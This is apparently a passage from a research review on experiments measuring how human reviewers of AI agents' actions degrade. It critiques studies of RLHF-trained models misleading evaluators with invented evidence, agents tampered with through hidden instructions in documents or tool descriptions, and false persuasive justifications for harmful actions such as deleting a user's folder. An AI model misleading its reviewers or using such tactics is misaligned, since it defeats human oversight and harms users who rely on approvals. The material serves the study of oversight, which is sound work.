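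At the end of the study, everyone should judge one more batch with no deadline and no queue. Reviewers who immediately do as well as the low-pressure group were only short of time. Those who keep rushing have probably picked up a habit and may need retraining as well as more time. Swaroop and colleagues' participants seem to have picked up such a habit.

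## Manipulated output

Manipulation changes the output, whereas fatigue, habituation and time pressure make a reviewer less able or less willing to look closely. Even a rested, unhurried and attentive reviewer may approve a bad action because the agent's explanation makes it look right, and this can happen on the first request.

When manipulated output misleads a reviewer, the reviewer's skill hasn't changed, so comparing the start and end of a session could miss the problem. The reviewer's judgment still counts as degraded if it is worse than that of a randomly assigned group who see the same actions without the manipulation. A study of manipulation therefore has to vary whether the output is manipulated.

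### What counts as manipulation

Manipulated output is output that design or training has shaped to win approval. An honest error can look just as convincing, but only by accident. An agent that misreads a date and asks to book the wrong flight has made an honest error. If it adds that the user has already confirmed the date, because sentences like that have won approval in the past, the request is manipulative even if nobody intended it.

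In open persuasion, the reviewer knows that someone is making a case and can check the reasons. An agent that argues for deleting a folder by citing an accurate list of its contents is persuading openly, but if the list is false, the agent is manipulating the reviewer.

Like manipulation, a confusing interface can hide a problem, but it also hides good reasons to approve, so reviewers should make more wrong approvals and more wrong rejections. Manipulation pushes them towards approval. A website made confusing so that people accept something they don't want is therefore manipulative.

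Manipulated output has at least three sources. A third party may tamper with an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads, so that the agent misleads its user. Training may reward a model for winning approval, which can lead it to manipulate reviewers even without an attacker. Or a deceptive website may mislead the agent, the reviewer or both.

### When training rewards approval

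Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the main model learns to produce outputs that score well. If raters overlook certain errors, the main model can earn a higher score by making its errors harder to see. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of an answer that looks sourced but isn't. Raters can tell it from a sourced answer only by checking, which takes a lot of work.

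*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people worse at judging its output. Thirty-five evaluators read a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Another ten evaluators, all students with Python programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

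Some outputs came from the model before RLHF and some from the model afterwards. Nobody told the evaluators which was which, and no one judged the same question twice. The model's correctness barely changed with training, but evaluators approved many more of its wrong outputs:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
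| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(The paper calls these approvals "false positives", but they are misses in the terms used here.)

The other published figures suggest that evaluators did not just become more lenient. In the programming task, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points overall and mistaken judgements by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs, and evaluators rejected correct programs about as often as before. In the first question task, mistaken judgements rose by 15.6 points and approvals by only 6.0, which implies that evaluators also rejected more of the correct answers. Rejections of correct answers seem to have fallen only in the second question task, by about two points.

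Evaluators were not trying less hard either. They used the full three minutes on questions answered by either version of the model. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's wrong answers included more convincing invented evidence, such as made-up statistics, and its arguments had fewer contradictions. Its wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually look for first, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote.

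Wen and colleagues also trained the model by rewarding correct output. Evaluators then approved more of its wrong outputs than before training, but the increase was much smaller than when the model was rewarded for approval. This suggests that rewarding approval caused most of the larger increase.

The comparison uses questions that both models got wrong, but one wrong program can be much worse than another. In one published example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed none. In another, the trained model's program also passed 26.8%, but the original's passed 58.3%. If the trained model's faults were often smaller, evaluators might have missed more of them for that reason alone.

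In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also criticize the training itself. They found that the code for the question task cut the passages so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, what was left did not contain enough information to find the right answer. The model that predicted people's ratings was not given the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

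They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and made smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They made these changes in only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many companies also shorten texts to save computing power, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That may be true, but a model that can't find the right answer has little to learn except how to sound convincing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading output. It is better evidence that people approve more wrong output when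 a model has learned, for whatever reason, to make it convincing.

### Noticing, identifying and rejecting

An agent may also mislead its user because someone has tampered with it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use an agent for everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or comparing the prices of two rides. Each person worked through three of nine scenarios. In most of the nine, the researchers had tampered with something the agent relied on, such as a document, its stored knowledge or the description of one of its tools.

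Participants saw one of three warnings. They noticed something unusual 8.6% of the time with a disclaimer at the start, 20.0% with a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. With the disclaimer, they identified the cause 2.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues write that they randomly assigned 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but their results tables list group sizes of 183, 60 and 60. The percentages fit only the sizes in the tables, and only if they are percentages of tasks instead of people (47 of 549 tasks is 8.6%, 36 of 180 is 20.0%, and 45 of 180 is 25.0%). The paper's claim that only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack is therefore probably wrong. Another table lists 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, as having noticed one.

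The mismatch also makes the warnings harder to compare. If 183 people saw the disclaimer, simple random assignment to three equal groups almost certainly did not produce a group of that size, so those people may have differed from the other participants from the start.

A more basic problem is that every task contained something wrong. There were no untouched tasks to show how often people report something odd when nothing has happened, and the researchers counted "unsure" as noticing. Suppose that people would report something odd in 5% of normal tasks. A standard correction for such guesses is

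(noticing rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

which reduces 8.6% to 3.8%. An alert that interrupts people might also make them more suspicious of everything. If it raised the false-alarm rate to 15%, the corrected figure for the alert would be about 12% instead of 25%.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, avoided this problem by including a control group. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For some, the chatbot was instructed to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. On a five-point scale, these people's agreement that the chatbot was trying to persuade them was only 0.13 points higher than that of people whose chatbot had no such instruction. Without the control group, the researchers could not have separated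 the effect of the hidden arguments from how persuasive people think any chatbot is.

Measuring whether reviewers identify the cause is less vulnerable to false alarms, because few people would describe a specific attack by luck. But it is too strict a test of a reviewer's job. Someone who rejects a ride because the price looks wrong has protected the user, even if they don't know that someone altered a tool's description. Measuring whether reviewers notice something odd would also count those who notice it and may approve the action anyway. Li and colleagues measured both with questionnaires, so their percentages don't show how often people would have rejected the agent's work.

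A study of approvals should therefore use rejection as its main measure, then ask reviewers what they noticed and what they thought was wrong. Their answers can show whether they rejected an action for a relevant reason, but the questions have to come after the last task. One sample questionnaire in the study, written for a single scenario, asks whether anything seemed unusual and then reveals that the output contained manipulated content. If participants answered it before their next task, they began that task knowing that output might be manipulated.

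Some of the scenarios may also have been unfair tests of the reviewer. With the interrupting alert, the noticing rate rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a ride comparison task. Li and colleagues suggest that checking the rides takes more mental effort. Reviewers may also have been unable to check the price without another source for it. Another scenario involved no attacker. The agent carried private medical details from one booking into another, which is an honest error by the definition used here.

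The paper also reports that technical experts are more susceptible than other people. With the disclaimer, experts noticed something in 6.8% of tasks (14 of 207) and others in 9.6% (33 of 342), a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.24).

### When people reject more but notice less

On deceptive websites, rejection and noticing can even move in opposite directions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Each of the 16 websites contained one deceptive design, such as a pre-ticked box or a confusingly worded question. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about deceptive designs.

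On average across the sites, participants avoided the deception 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising the agent. But they reported seeing no deceptive design in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected and missed misleading claims elsewhere on the page.

Participants often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This protected them from deceptions they had not seen. However, every site was deceptive, so someone who stopped the agent every time would have scored 100%. Without honest sites for comparison, researchers can't distinguish good judgement from general suspicion.

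Some of the success under supervision was also due to the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the deception on 11 of the 16 sites and paused to ask for confirmation on the other five. A supervisor could therefore succeed on the 11 sites by doing nothing. The other five are a better test of supervision, and on those the average avoidance rate was 33% when people worked alone and 54% when they supervised.

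The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four, and a decline in two. In the larger decline, on a site that pushed people to register, the share who avoided the deception fell from 40% to 25%, which probably means four of ten people working alone and three of 12 supervising. Results for individual designs are therefore too imprecise to show which deceptions supervision helps with.

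### How often manipulation reaches people

Most laboratory studies expose every participant to the manipulation, so they can't show how much harm it does when people encounter it only occasionally. Velez and colleagues measured the effects of both occasional and guaranteed exposure. Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary chatbot had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. That moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 shifted by about 1 percentage point in the first case and 21 in the second.

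Open persuasion can therefore be much stronger than hidden persuasion, even though people recognise it. One reason is that the hidden-argument group saw less of the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. When the subject did come up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition.

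The estimated effect on people who encountered the hidden arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, so exposure doesn't fully explain why those arguments had less effect than the open conversation. Delay may explain some of the rest, because the researchers asked about people's views immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a hidden argument.

These results are a poor guide to how often manipulated approval requests would succeed. A chatbot can only influence an opinion when a suitable topic comes up, but an agent can attach a justification to every request, and the reviewer has to answer before the agent continues. Opinions about basic income also can't be marked right or wrong, so the experiment measures influence, not whether people became worse at judging.

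The study's weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for hidden arguments encountered more than twice as many as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. If manipulation works the same way in approval requests, it would lower reviewers' performance by a roughly constant amount rather than making it decline over time.

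### Three matched versions of a request

To show that manipulation is why reviewers miss a bad action, a study needs at least three versions of each request. Suppose a user has told an agent to delete old temporary files and nothing else:

- **Correct:** The command deletes only old temporary files, and the agent describes it plainly.
- **Plainly wrong:** The command also deletes a folder of the user's work, and the agent lists the folder without comment.
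- **Persuasively wrong:** The command is the same as in the plainly wrong version, but the agent claims that the folder contains only temporary copies. A file list on the screen shows that this is false.

Researchers use the correct version to measure the false-alarm rate. Without the plainly wrong version, they couldn't tell whether reviewers believed the false justification or never read the request. The file list gives reviewers a way to discover the truth, without which a mistake wouldn't show bad judgment.

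Different problems should then produce different patterns of rejection. These figures are only illustrative:

| Reviewer | Rejects correct requests | Rejects plainly wrong requests | Rejects persuasively wrong requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and checks the justification | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| Reads carefully but believes the justification | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| Approves half of all requests unread | 5% | 35% | 35% |
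| Struggles with a confusing screen | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Using the same command in both wrong versions makes them equally wrong. The descriptions should also be about equally long, since a longer one leaves a hurried reviewer less time to check the command. Each reviewer should see only one version of a given request, with the versions counterbalanced across reviewers.

The commands should be neither too easy nor too hard to judge. Researchers can check this by having a separate group judge them without descriptions or a time limit. They should not match the two wrong versions on how often people catch them with the descriptions in place, because making an error harder to catch is what manipulation does.

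Researchers cannot hold the action constant when manipulation shapes the whole output, as it did in the programs that Wen and colleagues studied. They could instead pair incorrect programs that fail a similar share of the official tests and whose faults are found equally often by experts without time pressure. This matching is weaker because the programs may still differ in other ways.

Comparing three versions of a request (plainly wrong, wrong with a persuasive justification, and correct) can show that persuasive justifications make reviewers miss more bad actions, but not that they make reviewers worse at telling bad actions from acceptable ones. Suppose reviewers reject 70% of the plainly wrong requests, 50% of the persuasively wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. If a persuasive justification doesn't affect how reviewers judge correct requests, their sensitivity (d′) falls from 1.81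 to 1.28. But if it also lowers rejections of correct requests to 3.5%, d′ stays at 1.81 and reviewers have only become more willing to approve. Adding a fourth version, a correct request with an equally persuasive but true justification, would distinguish these two cases.

Detecting a 10-point gap between the two wrong versions takes about 356 judgements of each, or about 60 reviewers who see six of each. To find out whether tired reviewers are easier to manipulate, researchers would compare this gap early and late in a session. Detecting an increase in the gap from 10 to 20 points takes about 710 judgements of each wrong version in each period.

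The source of the persuasive text also matters. Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting misleading output from a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. People may also respond differently to deliberate and accidental manipulation. A study of tampered agents can reasonably use researcher-written justifications, but a study of training should use output from a model that has learned to win approval.

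### Reviewers who expect to be misled

Participants who know that some requests are manipulative may not behave like people at work. A programmer who uses an agent every day has probably heard that AI makes mistakes, but doesn't expect someone to have planted a deception among the next 20 requests.

Most of these experiments put people somewhat on their guard. The evaluators in the RLHF study knew their job was to find errors, and they earned more for correct decisions. The researchers had also dropped candidates who did badly in training, including those who agreed blindly with the model. Ordinary users may therefore be even easier to mislead, although many can take longer than three minutes over an important decision.

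In the study of tampered agents, everyone received some kind of warning. But only 24% of the people who were shown the disclaimer reported noticing it, so most of that group may have behaved as if they had not been warned. The people in the basic income experiment knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Because this was true of every group, it can't explain the differences between them, but it may have made all the effects smaller.

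A general warning that the agent can make mistakes probably has little effect on how realistically participants behave. But telling them that some justifications are false makes them look for tricks instead of judging actions, so they would probably catch more bad actions and also reject more good ones.

A specific warning is still useful as an experimental condition. Near the end of the study, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the reviewers that some justifications are false. If those reviewers can then tell persuasive but wrong requests from correct ones, they were able to check the claims but had not been doing so. If they still can't, they probably need better information or more training.

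Participants can also become suspicious without a warning, since anyone who catches one false justification may start to doubt the rest. Researchers should therefore randomise when the first persuasively wrong request appears and analyse it separately. Each reviewer has only one first encounter, so detecting a 10-point difference between plainly and persuasively wrong requests from first encounters alone would take about 712 reviewers instead of 60. Researchers would also have to withhold the study's purpose from all of them, which needs its own ethical justification.

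## Whether results carry over to real work

Participants in an experiment know someone is studying them, and many suspect that some requests are traps. Programmers at work have real files to lose, other things to do, and little reason to expect a trap. A decline measured in one setting may therefore be larger, smaller or absent in the other.

### Realism and validity

Ecological validity is the degree to which a study's results hold in the real work it is meant to represent. It is easy to confuse with surface realism, which is how closely the study's materials resemble those used in that work.

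A test can be unrealistic in ways that have little or no effect on what it measures. Many airports, for example, project stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags to test whether security officers (screeners) spot them. Some of the results look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners search 600 of these images. In about one image in six, the projected item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, the miss rate at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Other items seemed to pass through solid objects, such as a bomb inside the heel of a shoe, but this had no measurable effect on detection.

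The reverse problem is probably more common in studies of agents. Even if a study copies a real product's approval screen exactly, its results may not carry over to real work if participants don't care what happens when they click "allow".

Results that carry over to real work may still not generalise to other people. An experiment on students might accurately predict how students would review an agent's work in their own projects, but not how professional programmers would.

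### From the laboratory to the workplace

Suppose an experiment finds that reviewers' sensitivity (d′) falls over two hours. Concluding that a company's programmers lose sensitivity in the same way takes at least six further premises:

1. **Prevalence:** The decline is about the same when bad actions are as rare as they are at work.
2. **Session length:** Programmers review for equally long stretches, with similar breaks.
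3. **Stakes:** Real consequences would not make people keep up their effort.
4. **Expertise:** Professionals decline as much as the participants did.
5. **Competing tasks:** Having other work to do would not change the decline.
6. **Knowing about the test:** People who don't know they are being tested would decline in the same way.

A decline measured in a study can carry over to real work even if overall performance differs. Professionals might catch 90% of bad actions where students catch 60%, and both groups might still lose ten points over two hours. The decline fails to carry over only if a feature of the setting changes it. In the 1993 flight simulations, for example, complacency appeared only when people had other tasks.

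Researchers also need to decide what counts as a target when they set prevalence. Donnelly and colleagues point out that airport screeners look for many prohibited items besides weapons, so they find something to reject more often than they would if they looked only for bombs. Programmers likewise reject some requests that are harmless but unwanted. A realistic study should match both the share of actions that reviewers have any reason to reject and the share that would do serious damage.

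### Two hours of reading mammograms

Some of the best evidence on long sessions of real work comes from breast screening in England. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammograms from more than a million women, about 1% of whom had cancer. Two experts examined each woman's images. The 360 experts in the study set their own pace and took breaks when they liked.

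The experts found about the same share of cancers however many women's images they had examined since their last break, up to 200. Over a session, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that the threshold (c) rose while d′ stayed the same. The order of the cases is unlikely to explain this, because in half of the original trial the two experts read the same images in opposite orders and both showed the pattern.

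Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that laboratory studies of vigilance lack ecological validity because participants know they are in a study and nobody is harmed if they miss something. That may partly explain why results differ between the laboratory and mammography. But mammography also differs from Mackworth's clock in pace, expertise and how long the image stays in view, and we can't tell from comparing the two which difference matters.

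The experts could also stop when they felt tired, so the data are weak evidence about people who have to continue. The estimate is fairly imprecise for a study of a million women. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five women examined (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with a plausible range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

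Even if a decline carries over, the harm it does may differ from one setting to another. An earlier study of 148 radiologists in Norway found that, over the first 100 cases of a session, correct detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that radiologists' threshold for flagging a case may have risen in both countries but led them to miss more cancers in Norway, where they may have started from a different threshold. Similarly, reviewers who reject almost anything odd can become somewhat more lenient without missing much, but the same change might be dangerous at a company where reviewers reject only the most blatant requests.

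### A simulated day of approvals

It is hard to tell whether the results of Yan's permission study carry over to real work, because it addresses a practical question about real products but differs from everyday use in almost every premise. Yan compared three ways for 113 people to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. One group of 34 allowed or denied every action. For another 44, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the agent should go ahead, ask first, or never do it.

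Rules that people wrote in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The main reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that came back to them (67%), while people who ruled on every action approved 40%.

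Those two percentages aren't quite comparable, because anyone who chose "never" for a category didn't get requests about it. But this can't explain the overall result, since 60% of all 245 overreach actions in the rules group went through, including those the rules decided automatically. It is unclear why this group approved so much. Too many requests is an unlikely reason, because they saw fewer on average (10.9) than people who decided on every action themselves (18).

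Whether the rules did worse also depends on the standard. Yan used two:

- **Task authorisation** asks whether the assigned task required the action.
- **Personal preference** asks whether the participant wanted the agent to do that kind of thing by itself, ask first, or never do it.

A task's requirements can conflict with the user's preferences. The task required the agent to book a ride to the airport, but a participant might still want it to ask before spending money. Judged by the task's requirements, the rules did clearly worse than approval of every action. Judged by preferences, outcomes matched people's earlier answers about 75% of the time with approval of every action and 74% with the AI model, and the rules were not measurably better or worse than the model. Researchers who want to apply the result to real products therefore have to decide whether those products should keep the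 agent to its task or do what the user likes.

People's preferences weren't stable either. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 requests for overreaching actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have given in.

The extra people Yan later recruited for the rules group don't seem to have caused its poor result. Among the 94 original participants, the gap between the rules and approval of every action was 25 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). But only 16 of those 94 were in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others. If participants were equally likely to be assigned to each group, chance would rarely produce such uneven numbers (p ≈ 0.002). Perhaps more people gave up when they had to write rules, in which case those who finished may have differed from those in the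 other groups.

The study provides no evidence about fatigue, because it took about 11 minutes and the order of the actions would have hidden any change. Among reviewers who ruled on every action, 88% approved the morning's only overreach, the call to the airport. The same group approved 35% of the overreach in the afternoon scene and 29% in the evening. The later actions were less appealing, so a plot of approvals over the simulated day would make it look as if reviewers became much more careful.

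Rules help by reducing the number of approval requests, which may make little difference over 18 actions but a lot over several thousand. Requiring approval of every action came out best in the simulation, but the ranking of designs could reverse after a month of use.

The low stakes are less of a threat to the comparison. Participants received a flat $10, and the agent couldn't touch their real accounts or money. They probably approved more than they would have if they'd had to pay for things like a $25 lounge pass themselves. But this applied to all three groups, so it undermines the comparison only if real money would have made one group much more careful than the others.

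### Analysts who check suspicious emails

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, came closer to real work in both expertise and stakes. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent in question. It sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or money. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 real emails, with pay that depended on speed and accuracy. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

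- The **control** group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The **aware** group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had called malicious first.
- The **blind** group saw the emails in that same order, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by attaching false verdicts. Each analyst's set included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared. The aware group missed it 46% of the time and the control group 17%.

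This looks like a large loss of judgement, but the aware group also rejected far fewer harmless emails. The averages for emails that the agent had cleared give these scores:

| Group | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 83% | 35% | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| Aware | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | 0.49 |

Most of the difference is in the threshold. The small gap in d′ could easily be due to chance, since each analyst judged only one wrongly cleared email.

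The higher threshold may have been sensible. The researchers had told the aware group that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which puts the odds that such an email was harmless at 19 to 1. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. The best cut-off, β*, is therefore 19 × ¼, or 4.75. With a d′ of 1.18, the best c is the natural logarithm of β* divided by d′, or about 1.3, so on accuracy points alone the aware group was still too suspicious.

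The verdicts may not have caused the whole difference. In the aware group, four of the first five emails were malicious, and the wrongly cleared one was the only malicious email among the next 20. In the control group, that email could appear anywhere in a queue that was 20% malicious. Analysts in the aware group may have missed it partly because malicious emails had become rare. The blind group saw emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its results could settle this, but the paper reports only that group's productivity results.

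Bono concludes that analysts gain little from checking emails the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with the agent anyway. But the aware group still caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails. If an agent wrongly clears 20% of malicious emails, as in the trial's more pessimistic scenario, ending these checks would let through another 11% of all malicious emails. Whether that is worth the time saved depends on how much damage those emails do.

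The trial also shows that job experience is a poor measure of expertise. Analysts with less than a year of experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, probably because junior staff do more of this work. A study of approvals should recruit people who regularly review agents' actions, whatever their seniority.

### A warning that did not always work

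It helps to check whether a result carries over to another experiment before asking whether it carries over to real work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning makes people less likely to follow an AI system's mistakes. Participants classified images of imaginary tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about 10, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the system.

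In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI system's recommendations were wrong, while others got no figure. The second, with 198 people online, replaced the figure with a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group without AI advice. These are the error rates on the mix of cells that the AI system got wrong:

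| Experiment | With AI advice: warned | With AI advice: not warned | AI switched off: warned | AI switched off: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2 | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3 | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

People without AI advice made errors on only 4% of these samples in the first phase of the third experiment, so the task was easy. The same general warning seemed to help a good deal in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third while the AI system was on. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the sample sizes make both compatible with a true reduction of around nine points.

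Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment still protected people after the AI system was switched off, because unwarned people made significantly more errors than the group without AI advice, while warned people didn't. But this doesn't show that warned and unwarned people differed, and the direct comparison between the two groups was not statistically significant.

In the first experiment, a third group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information as 20% wrong. Their error rate with AI advice was 20%, between those of the other two groups but not significantly different from either. How researchers phrase an agent's accuracy may therefore change how much participants rely on it.

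These warnings appeared once, at the start of an online task that took about 14 minutes. A disclaimer that appears under an agent's replies every day may have much less effect, since people can get used to it.

### Planting bad items in live work

The most direct way to find out whether a decline happens at work is to measure it there. Airports do this with projected images, because each screener's answer shows whether they found an item known to be present. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 remark by Broadbent about using it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

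*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took at a European airport over four years. The system projected an item into 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew about the system but not which bags it would alter, and they learned at once whether they had found a projected item. EU rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many items.

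It took about 100 projected items per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, provided the items were hard enough. (Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them.) Decisions about individuals need at least 0.8. The standard formula for a test that is k times as long is

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the original reliability. Reaching 0.8 from 0.7 takes a k of about 1.7, or 171 projected items. At 2.9% of bags, that is about 5,900 bags per screener. If scores for agent approvals were equally consistent and 1% of requests were seeded, each reviewer would need to see about 17,000 requests. Live seeding is therefore better at showing whether a whole workforce gets worse than at showing which individuals do.

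Buser and colleagues also compared these scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected items did better in the covert tests. This is good evidence that the scores reflect screeners' ability to detect real items, although an earlier study found a modest correlation (0.31) in one dataset and none in another.

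A score can rank people correctly and still overstate how well they perform. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which airport staff missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives, while screeners at the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied missed about 12% of projected items. The airports and items differed, so the gap isn't a fair measure of the overstatement, but a company shouldn't assume that its reviewers catch real problems as often as seeded ones.

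Results on how time at work affects detection are mixed. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which detection of projected items dropped by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high, and then fell faster. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise another field study, which compared screeners who worked the usual 20 minutes with others who could continue for up to an hour. Both groups found about the same share of projected items.

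Airport screening systems that plant test threats usually record only hits and misses, so a drop in hits could mean lower sensitivity or a higher threshold for flagging a bag. Some airports instead show complete stored images of bags, including harmless ones, so they can also measure false alarms. A company that plants test requests among its agents' real ones should likewise include acceptable actions as well as bad ones. It would also have to match the agent's usual wording, so that reviewers can't recognise the test requests, and get some form of consent.

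Many organisations also send their employees simulated phishing emails and count how many click the link. The emails arrive during ordinary work, when people are busy and may not be thinking about security. But the click rate measures only misses, so an employee who never opens email would have a perfect score. Of the 93 randomly chosen reports from Microsoft employees in Bono's trial, 82 concerned harmless emails. False alarms are therefore common among reported emails, but calculating a false-alarm rate would also require the number of harmless emails that employees didn't report.

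### What experiments leave out

In most of these studies, the reviewer's job begins when a finished request appears. Passi and Singh did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a laboratory whose team tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Their fieldwork suggests that much of the work happens before and around the moment a request appears.

One task was to classify the movements of a walking fly's legs. The lead researcher, referred to as Ryo, first looked at a simple graph of the left and right legs. The lines should rise and fall in turn, because a fly's legs alternate. If they didn't, he knew something had gone wrong earlier. Devising a check like this may be the most skilled part of a reviewer's job, but reviewers in experiments rarely get the chance to do it.

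The bad actions seeded in experiments are usually visible to someone who reads the screen carefully. A study that includes only those may overstate how much attention alone can achieve, because even a good check can miss an error. For example, Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame, yet the code runs and the graph still looks plausible.

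The team also had to decide how much to tell the agent in advance. Short instructions left the agent to choose its own method, which made its assumptions easier to see. Detailed instructions risked giving away the solution, and the project's supervisor asked, "What would we call cheating?" Researchers settle such questions before anyone takes part in an experiment, but reviewers at work settle them as they go, and their instructions affect which errors the agent makes.

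Reviewers at work also have far more to read than a typical experiment gives them. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A reviewer who skips most of such a record may be using their time reasonably.

Passi and Singh's fieldwork mostly describes people who examined an agent's work after the agent had finished. A few cases from one laboratory can't show how often reviewers miss errors or whether they get worse at reviewing. The cases are most useful for deciding what to include in an experiment, such as errors that reviewers would find only by running their own tests.

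### Choosing a setting

No affordable study can reproduce all six features of real work, but each cause of worse reviewing depends on only some of them. Time pressure acts immediately, so a short online session can test it, but such a session is too short to test fatigue. Researchers can therefore use the cheapest setting that keeps the features the cause depends on. Live seeding can then show how large the problem is at a particular workplace.

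| Cause | Cheapest setting that can test it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of bad actions | Online experiment in which many people judge about 100 requests each, at randomly assigned prevalences | Whether expectations that form over months have a larger effect |
| Time pressure | Online experiment of under an hour, with randomly assigned deadlines and queue lengths | Whether pressure from managers and colleagues works the same way |
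| Manipulation | Online experiment with matched versions of each request, for people who understand the actions | How often manipulated requests occur at work |
| Complacency | Supervised session with a side task and an agent whose record varies at random | Whether trust that builds up over months has a larger effect |
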